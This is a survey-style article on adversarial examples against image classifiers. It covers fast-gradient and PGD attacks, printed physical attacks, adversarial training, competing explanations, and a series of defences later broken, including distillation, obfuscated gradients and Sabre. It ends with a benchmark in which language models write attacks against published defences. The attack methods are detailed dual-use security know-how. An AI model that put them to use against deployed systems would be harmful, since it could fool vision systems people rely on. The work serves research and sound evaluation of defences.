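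In the paper's best-known illustration, the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labels a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. Changing each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, leaves the picture looking identical to a person, but GoogLeNet then labels it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

The researchers also measured error rates on whole test sets. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and ships. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

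| Classifier and data | $\epsilon$ | Errors on altered images | Average confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The changes to the digits were a quarter of the range from black to white, far larger than the change to the panda. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this by noting that almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily.

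The RBF network, which is confident only near examples it has stored, made many mistakes but assigned them almost no confidence. This supports the linear account, since the RBF network was the least linear of the classifiers. But the researchers could not train deep networks built from similar units well. They suggested that the linearity that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to fool.

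They explained transfer in the same way. If networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, a change that fools one should fool the others and produce the same wrong answer. They altered digits to fool a maxout network and tested them on two simpler classifiers, a linear one and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks the figure was 54.3%, still far above chance. Combining networks gave little protection. An attack on the average of twelve maxout networks caused errors on 91.1% of digits.

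### Training against the fast attack

Because the examples were now cheap, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new ones throughout training. Their adversarial training minimised the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on altered images:

$$\tilde J = \tfrac12 J(\theta,x,y) + \tfrac12 J\big(\theta,\,x+\epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\,y\big).$$

Adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, leaving the error rate at 86% or higher. Adversarial training also slightly reduced the error rate on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.78% with a larger network.

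The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. The test also used the same one-step attack as the training, so it showed little about other attacks.

### Printed photographs

Researchers had so far tested adversarial examples for neural networks by giving the network an altered image file. An attacker who wants to fool a system that uses a camera cannot control the pixels so precisely. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered images, photographed them, and tested whether the photographs still fooled the network.

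They attacked Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, in three ways. The first was the fast method. The second, the basic iterative method, repeats the fast method in steps of one brightness level and, after each step, moves any value beyond the limit back to it. The third takes similar small steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the image, so that a dog might be classified as an aeroplane.

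They printed the pictures on an office printer and photographed them with a handheld phone, under ordinary indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. A program cropped the pictures automatically using QR codes in the corners of each page. The table gives the classifier's accuracy when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 of the 255 levels, with 102 randomly chosen images for each method.

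| Method | Altered files | Photographs of altered images | Photographs of unaltered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that fooled the classifier most often with digital files did so least often once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods depend on subtle patterns of exact pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy. A second test supported this. It used only attacked images that the classifier had confidently misclassified as digital files, which should have favoured the attacker. Accuracy on the photographs fell to 5.1% for the fast method but rose to 60.0% and 87.5% for the iterative ones.

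"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" (2016) reported that an attacker using the fast method could expect the classifier to get about two thirds of the photographs of altered, printed images wrong. The classifier also got a fifth of the photographs of unaltered images wrong, so the attack added about 43 percentage points to the error rate. In a less formal demonstration, printed images also fooled a phone app that used a different network.

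In the same year, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition systems with printed patterns for glasses frames. They made large changes, but only within the frames. Unlike Kurakin's group, they designed the patterns to still work when photographed. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) observed that the Kurakin group's plain printed pictures seemed to work only directly in front of the camera, with little variation in distance, angle or light.

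*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with an iPhone 13 Pro and the same limits on the changes, but got a different result. Printing destroyed the effect of both fast and iterative attacks. When the researchers instead calculated the loss from the network's outputs on photographs of the printouts, they often reduced its accuracy to zero. An attack designed only for files may or may not survive printing, but an attacker who accounts for the printer and camera has a good chance of success.

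### A standard problem and a competition

By this time most studies of adversarial examples had the same design. The researcher took a public image dataset, limited how much each image could be changed, gave the attacker full knowledge of the network, and reported the network's accuracy on the altered test images. Anyone with a trained network could do this in an afternoon and get a single number to compare with other people's.

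Goodfellow and colleagues had justified the limit on each pixel's change by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than one brightness step, so a classifier should not respond to them. But the limit of 0.25 they used for MNIST is about 64 steps. In practice, researchers came to choose a limit for each dataset.

Scores were comparable only if everyone ran the same attack. The free software library CleverHans provided standard versions of the main attacks, eleven of them by version 2.1.0. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) warned in the library's manual, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, that a high score could mean either a robust network or a badly programmed attack. They asked researchers to report the library version, the attack and its settings. If fixing a bug would change published scores, the library's main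 version number would go up.

The sample report by Papernot and colleagues gave an accuracy of 97.9% against the fast gradient sign method with $\epsilon$ = 0.3. They also claimed that a high accuracy measured with CleverHans would indicate a robust network. This claim is too strong, because a correctly programmed attack can still be weak, and the fast method is among the weakest in the library.

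Google Brain tried to solve this problem in 2017 with a competition at NIPS, in which independent teams wrote the attacks and the defences. As Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images, then ran every defence on the results. They limited changes to each pixel to 4, 8, 12 or 16 of the 255 levels, choosing the limit at random for each batch. The final round had 107 defences, 91 attacks that aimed for any wrong answer, and 65 that aimed for a particular one. The attackers could not see or query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer.

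A team from Tsinghua University won all three tracks. Their attacks were versions of the basic iterative method that kept a running total of past gradients,

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The total, known as momentum, makes the search less sensitive to the peculiarities of the network it is attacking. In the track that allowed any wrong answer, the team also attacked eight networks at once, since a change that fools all of them is more likely to fool an unknown one. This attack caused errors 78.2% of the time across all defences, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' version of the fast method. In the harder track, the team's attack produced the chosen wrong answer 40.2% of the time.

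Their defence was a network trained to remove the alterations before classification. It classified 95.3% of the altered images correctly on average, but only 11.8% of those made by the attack that worked best against it. The defence with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, finished 24th. The ranking used the average over all attacks, so a defence could rank highly even if it failed against one attack, and a real attacker would look for that attack.

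### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the worst case the goal of training. They wrote the contest between attacker and defender as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The attacker chooses the change $\delta$ from an allowed set $S$ to maximise the loss $L$, and the defender chooses the weights that minimise the average of this worst-case loss. The idea comes from robust optimisation, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work on statistics from 1939 onwards. Globerson and Roweis had used the same structure in 2006 for an opponent who deletes features.

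In a deep network, the attacker's problem has many separate peaks, and a search may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues searched with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is the basic iterative method started from a random point within the limit:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

Here $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the image back to the nearest allowed image. For several test images, they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points. The loss peaks they found were far apart but almost equally high. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks.

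At each training step they altered the images with PGD and then updated the weights on the altered images as usual. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of the loss at the worst-case image can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. A network is not perfectly smooth and PGD does not find the exact worst case, but the loss fell steadily in practice.

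The table shows the accuracy of the trained networks when the attack could change each value by up to 0.3 of the full range on MNIST and 8 of the 255 levels on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 (CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

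With ordinary training, the MNIST network had an accuracy of only 6.4% against the fast method. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images, which was 95.2% with ordinary training. It also required larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, they learned only to give the same answer for every image.

Networks trained against the fast method at these limits adapted to the narrow range of examples that the method produces and had no resistance to PGD. The 17.9% error rate from 2014 therefore looks doubtful as a measure of robustness, because it came from a one-step test at a similar limit.

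Mądry and colleagues wrote that robust networks "may be within current reach", and they invited other researchers to attack theirs. They described their approach as a way to get a security guarantee. If the worst-case loss is small for every image, no allowed change can fool the network. But PGD finds a large loss that may not be the largest, so the accuracies in the table are upper limits on accuracy against the worst allowed changes.

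The limit on the changes also has to suit the data. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey. An earlier study had reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7, which no classifier could achieve against a competent attack.

### Objections to the linear account

If the loss were exactly linear within the limit, a single fast step would be the best possible attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that iterative attacks do considerably better. In the CIFAR-10 results above, for example, accuracy was 56.1% after one step and 45.8% after 20.

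*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the assumption behind the linear account. Many networks are made of exactly linear pieces, and one can calculate where a straight line through the input space passes from one piece to another. The line from an image to its fast-gradient version crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did. The researchers concluded that the assumption is false.

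Their conclusion is too strong, because a path made of many short pieces can still be almost straight. Mądry and colleagues found that when the limit on the size of the change was small, the loss was often linear enough for the fast method to find nearly the same examples as PGD. The linear account therefore works fairly well for small changes but not for large ones, and it doesn't explain why networks give so much weight to patterns that people cannot see.

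Other researchers have looked for the cause in geometry or in a shortage of data. Some proved that, for certain kinds of data, every classifier has a boundary close to most inputs. These results cannot be the whole explanation for ordinary image datasets, because adversarial training produces fairly robust classifiers for them. In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues studied a simple model in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with the square root of the number of dimensions (about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values).

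### Fragile features that really predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks rely on patterns that people cannot see because those patterns really do help to classify ordinary images. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it is correlated with the label, and robustly useful if it still is after the worst allowed change:

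$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network uses non-robust features as readily as it uses features such as ears or tails.

To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. For each training image, they picked a class at random and altered the image so that the network assigned it to that class. Spread evenly over the image, the change would move each value by only about two of the 255 levels. They then relabelled the image with the new class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and to a person the whole dataset would look mislabelled.

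They trained a second network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. The labels in its training data did not match what the images showed, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also applied to real photographs.

In a harder version, they shifted every label to the next class on the list, so that all dogs were labeled "frog". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then classify every real dog as a frog. The second network still classified 43.7% of the real photographs correctly. On larger ImageNet photographs in nine classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted ones.

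They also tried to remove the fragile features from the training data. For each training image, they made a new one that produced nearly the same activity in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A network trained in the ordinary way on the new images had 48.2% accuracy under a weak attack, compared with 4.5% for one trained the same way on the original images and 82.5% for one trained adversarially. This suggests that much of the vulnerability comes from the data, although adversarial training still did much better.

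The theory explains transfer, since networks trained on similar data will find the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that transferred examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from the shifted labels.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran made some that do not transfer and from which a second network learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them separately. Gabriel Goh showed that some visible information had leaked into the randomly labelled images. The leak was small and cannot explain the results for shifted labels, where the visible information was misleading.

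Others question whether the features are properties of the world or products of the training method. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that they help only in supervised learning, which uses labelled examples. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats this as a philosophical question, and cites experiments in which people guessed a network's label for some kinds of adversarial image more often than chance. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that fragile features can also mislead a network on unaltered photographs. Adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones on some ordinary test images.

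### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that adversarial examples arise from how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if few of them occur at once, but their directions then have to overlap. This is called superposition. Suppose one feature overlaps with 200 others by 0.05 each. An attacker who raises each of the 200 by 0.05 raises the first by 200 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.5, because many negligible effects add up, as in the linear account of 2014.

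They tested this on small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 units. As the features became rarer, the networks packed more of them in and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced packing, and only indirectly. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the network's internal activity from a few features at a time, and it did better on adversarially trained versions. This result fits the theory but does not show that superposition makes real networks vulnerable.

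*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also found that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability in artificial settings. It attributes transfer to similar patterns of overlap in networks trained on similar data. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the superposition theory with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, so it has fewer to fit into the same space. In an artificial dataset with known features, the network dropped exactly the fragile ones.

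Salvatore and colleagues write that there is still no consensus on the cause of adversarial examples, and they propose a geometric one. They consider all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. By their measure, real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary in about 10 dimensions, but the images that a standard network assigns to a class this confidently vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. A set that fills almost the whole space passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, the sets had fewer dimensions for the more robust networks, although even the best network's set had about 250.

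The way they found these images makes the result hard to interpret. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network became confident. In a fragile network this takes only a tiny change, so the final images are still almost pure noise and vary in nearly every dimension. The fragility may therefore partly cause the high count that is meant to explain it.

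## Defences proposed and broken, 2015 to 2026

Researchers proposed many defences for image classifiers besides adversarial training, and most failed soon after publication. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. In November 2015, defensive distillation became one of the first defences reported to be almost completely effective.

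### Defensive distillation

A classification network usually ends by computing a number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_n$ into probabilities:

$$F_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}.$$

The constant $T$, called the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

Distillation was originally a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used it with two networks of the same size. They trained the first at a high temperature and recorded the probabilities it gave for each training image. A badly written 7, for example, might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". They trained the second network at the same temperature, using these probabilities instead of the plain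 labels, and set the temperature back to 1 after training. They expected the second network to be less overconfident and less sensitive to small changes to the input.

They tested distillation with their own attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. For each of 100 test images, they tried to produce each of the nine wrong labels, changing at most 112 values per image. At a temperature of 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.9% to 0.45% on MNIST digits and from 87.9% to 5.1% on CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

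Their explanation started from the effect of pixel $j$ on the probability of class $i$:

$$\partial_j F_i = \frac{F_i}{T}\Big(\partial_j z_i - \sum_l F_l\,\partial_j z_l\Big).$$

Here $\partial_j$ means the rate of change as pixel $j$ gets brighter. If the logits stay the same, a higher temperature makes the effect smaller. Papernot and colleagues supposed that the network would keep its low sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, though they wrote that this needed more formal analysis. Distillation did shrink the gradients. The average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation.

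But during training, the network makes up for the division by $T$ by producing logits about $T$ times as large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Once the temperature is 1 again, nothing scales these logits down. If there are two classes and the correct one's logit is 5 higher, the other class has a probability of about 0.7%. If it is 500 higher, the probability is about $10^{-217}$, which the computer stores as zero in a 32-bit number. The gradient also becomes zero, so an attack that follows it cannot start. However, multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change which one is largest, so the boundaries between the classes do not move.

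In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that their defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method. The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that they could defeat the defence by scaling down the logits before the softmax and making two other small changes to a standard attack. They got the network to assign a wrong label of their choice to 96.4% of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

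Their longer paper followed in August, with new attacks that worked on the logits directly. To make a network give the label $t$, the attack minimises the size of the change plus a multiple of

$$\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term is positive as long as some other class has a larger logit than $t$. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far $t$ has to lead before the attack stops increasing the lead. This attack succeeded on every image they tried, with and without distillation.

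Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had "added almost no value". Their results support this better for the digits than for the photographs, where the average Euclidean size of the change rose from 0.33 to 0.60 with distillation. They got a more convincing result by varying the temperature between 1 and 100 on MNIST. The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, but the average change that the new attack needed was unrelated to it.

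They also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. With $\kappa$ set to 40, digits altered to fool an ordinary network fooled the distilled one every time. The fast gradient sign method still failed against distillation even after they scaled down the logits, a result that remained unexplained.

Co-authors of the original defence later modified it to deal with the hidden gradients, according to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022). They still thought its most appealing feature was that it "does not require that the defender generate adversarial samples".

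### Gradient masking in one dimension

Distillation failed because of gradient masking. A defence masks the gradient when it gives the attacker no useful direction to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist near the original input.

Suppose a detector scores an input $x$ between 0 and 1 as $1-2x$ and blocks it if the score is above zero, so it blocks every input below 0.5. An attacker has an input of 0.42 and can change it by up to 0.1. The gradient of the score is −2, so the attacker raises the input to 0.5 and gets through. The defender then adds a step that rounds every input down to one decimal place before scoring it.

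| Input | Original score | Original gradient | Score with rounding | Gradient with rounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.42 | 0.16 | −2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.46 | 0.08 | −2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | −2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.51 | −0.02 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding turns the detector's score into a step function. The gradient is zero on every step, so a gradient attack that starts at 0.42 never moves, and a tester might report that the detector resisted it completely. But the detector blocks exactly the same inputs as before, because the blocking threshold, 0.5, is at the edge of a step.

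The attacker can get around this in several ways. They can take the direction from the original gradient and use the rounded score only to check whether the attack has worked. They can also attack the old detector and send the result to the new one. Even a random value between 0.32 and 0.52 gets through one time in ten.

### Nine defences at one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that presented a defence as resistant to white-box attacks without offering a formal proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

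Thermometer encoding, which closely resembles the rounding example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten digits 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged. Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the encoding in place, but replaced the encoding's steps with smooth ramps when they calculated the gradient. They called this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

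Other defences used randomness. One resized each image at random and added a border of random width, so the gradient for one random choice could be misleading for the next. Its designers had written that an attack on many random choices at once would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of random transformations $t_k$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_k(x)).$$

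The table gives the accuracy under attack for four of the defences.

| Defence | Images | Original paper | New attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming images, for example by rebuilding them from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image to a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

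Adversarial training worked less well with thermometer encoding than without it. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the network that Mądry's group had trained without the encoding. The encoded network had been trained against a weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one. The review did not refute the claims for Mądry's method or for a related method, whose reported accuracy was only 16% with changes to the image limited to about half the usual size.

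Readers could have noticed some of these problems in the original results. In the thermometer paper, the white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but examples transferred from another network lowered it to 67%. An attacker with full access can also use transferred examples, so a white-box attack that does worse than transfer is too weak. Athalye and colleagues listed other warning signs, including single-step attacks that work better than iterative ones, random guessing that finds examples the gradient-based attack misses, and a larger perturbation limit that doesn't help the attacker.

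Some of the defences' designers replied. One group, whose method rebuilt images from patches, said that the method might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how it chose the patches. Another group said that they had meant their method for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence, although their paper had argued that it could detect them reliably.

### Thirteen more, after new guidelines

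In February 2019 Carlini and eight others published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist for testing defences. They included Goodfellow, Mądry and Papernot, whose distillation defence Carlini had helped to break. They recommended using several kinds of attack, checking that each had run long enough, and above all using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence being tested. They also warned that the items were "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defence could pass all of them and an effective one could fail some, as Mądry's did.

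Almost no papers on defences included adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether this change had made the defences any better. They chose thirteen defences from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) conferences to illustrate different ideas, and reported the results for all of them.

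The 2020 attacks lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences well below the published figures, in most cases to that of an undefended network. The thirteen were not a random sample, so the result does not give a failure rate for the whole field. But reviewers at leading conferences had accepted all thirteen papers, and the attacks needed no new techniques. Before publishing, the researchers who carried out the attacks contacted the designers of every defence. All but one group replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

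Many of the papers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. Others had given the attack a poor goal. For example, if a defence includes a detector, the attack might maximise the sum of the classifier's error and a score for how harmless the detector rates the image. The attack can keep increasing this sum by raising the classifier's error while the detector still catches the image. Tramèr and colleagues call such a goal inconsistent, since a higher value does not mean a better attack. One alternative is to alter the image until an inner layer of the network responds to it in the same way as to an ordinary image of another class. This often fools the detector as well.

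Gradient masking also persisted. One defence kept only the largest outputs of each layer, which made the network's answers jump with tiny changes in the input. Its designers intended this to make gradients useless. Other designers denied at length that their defences relied on masking. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that all of these defences did, and that defences were failing in the same ways as two years before.

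### A standard attack and a leaderboard

In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released an automatic attack called AutoAttack, a month after Tramèr and colleagues had argued that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* describes AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and has no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD, a third looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, does not use gradients. A network counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

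The combination helps even when the four attacks have similar success rates. If two attacks each leave a network with 60% accuracy but fool it on entirely different images, its accuracy against both together is only 20%. One version of PGD maximises a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so large logits alone can't hide the gradient as they did in distilled networks.

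RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy against AutoAttack. It restricts entries to keep out designs that only make gradient attacks fail. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack flags that its accuracy figure may be too high. Its maintainers therefore treat the automatic test as a minimum, which is consistent with Tramèr and colleagues' advice.

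The standard limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 is a change of 8 out of 255 brightness levels to each pixel value. In May 2026 CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* listed three models from the leaderboard, described in papers from 2021 and 2023, with accuracies of 71.1%, 70.7% and 66.1%. The list is incomplete, so the leaderboard's top score may well be higher. The network that Mądry's group trained in 2017 scored 45.8% against the strongest PGD attack they tried.

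Part of the gain came from more data. A copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on Carlini's website, shows that the leading model, with 71.1%, and the runner-up both trained on 50 million additional synthetic images. The leading model classified 93.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. An attacker could therefore still cause errors on more than a fifth of all the photographs with changes that are hard to see.

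AutoAttack remains popular. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for instance, used it to measure robustness on 1,024 images per model. But many papers use other attacks. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues complain that researchers run these attacks on different models, with unchecked code and unequal amounts of computation. They built AttackBench, which ranks implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions.

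### Defences with proofs

A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against another. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the network's answer for a given image. Such a proof can be based on the limit that Szegedy's group calculated in 2013 on how much each layer can magnify a small change.

RobustBench accepts certified models, and Athalye and colleagues left two of them out of their 2018 review. But the proofs cover only changes within a stated limit. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, by Ghiasi and colleagues, which makes changes that exceed the limit but are hard for a person to notice. The network then gives the wrong label with a certificate. The survey calls this breaking the defence, but the theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that images close to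 the altered one will get the same label, even if that label is wrong.

### Sabre

*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the guidelines of Tramèr and colleagues with greatly reducing the number of poor defences that gain attention. In the same year, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted Sabre, a defence by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras with an impossible result. Sabre filters and reconstructs images before classifying them.

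The paper on the Sabre defence reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change every pixel by half its range. But such an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, which limits any classifier to about 10%, the accuracy of guessing. Carlini (2024) noticed this in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, and also that in one test Sabre's accuracy was 83% on unaltered images but 94% under attack. Sabre's designers replied that the defence removes noise and so improves the images. Carlini answered that leaving the images alone would then be a stronger attack than the ones in the paper.

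In a separate technical paper, Carlini (2024) traced the failure to the code that tested the defence. The code used BPDA to replace a usable gradient, which masked the real one. Changing one line reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to zero. By Carlini's account, Diallo and Patras replied that they had released incomplete code, and sent a new version with a rounding step that their paper had not described. BPDA is useful for steps like rounding, but the new code did not use it. Changing one more line brought accuracy below that of the undefended network.

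The designers said they had left out the extra details for lack of space and because these were not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that if the rounding was not essential, the defence was already broken without it, and if it was essential, the paper should have described it. In late May the designers sent a third version with much larger changes. Carlini disabled one line of it, and accuracy fell to zero again.

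In 2023, the same conference had accepted another paper with an impossible claim. It reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when the attacker could change each pixel by 2.5 times its full range. Changing each pixel by up to its full range is enough to turn any image into any other.

### Why reviewers missed the errors

The grey-square argument requires no expertise in attacks, and Carlini and others had published it as advice for researchers years earlier. Carlini thought the reviewers were either unable or too overworked to do the work properly. Carlini also guessed that people are less suspicious of a claimed solution than they would be of a claimed proof of a famous conjecture because they do not realise how hard the problem is.

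Carlini had suggested three causes in 2020. The first was that testing a defence well is difficult, especially for people trained in machine learning, who are not used to thinking like an attacker. The second was a shortage of qualified reviewers. Each main machine learning conference was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences, so some would reach only reviewers with no experience of attacks. The third was that researchers had little reason to try hard to break their own work. A researcher who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has a negative result, which conferences rarely accept.

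Carlini also complained that reviewers rejected modest defences that worked only under restricted conditions, and favoured those with high accuracy under every condition. This preference would help papers with flawed tests get accepted, because among equally weak defences, the one with the worst test will have the highest reported accuracy.

Researchers get little reward for checking other people's defences. According to Carlini and colleagues, they do not usually count breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to cover eight or more at once. A flawed defence may therefore stand for some time before anyone tests it. In the post about Sabre, Carlini offered to buy dinner for the first person to break the next defence to appear at a top security conference.

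### Attacks written by language models

AutoAdvExBench tests whether a language model can break such defences. To build it, Carlini and colleagues searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large preprint server over ten years and found 211 distinct defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it depended on outdated software, and got 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defences, written to be easy to understand, from a course on breaking defences.

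The model receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within the standard limits. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. In the March 2025 version, the model had to work in four stages: get the defence running on single images, obtain a usable gradient, try the fast gradient sign method, and then build a multi-step attack.

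The best model on real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations. It often failed at the second stage because the defence contained a step with no obvious gradient. Sometimes it produced a gradient that pointed in a useless direction, and it did not find the cause. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

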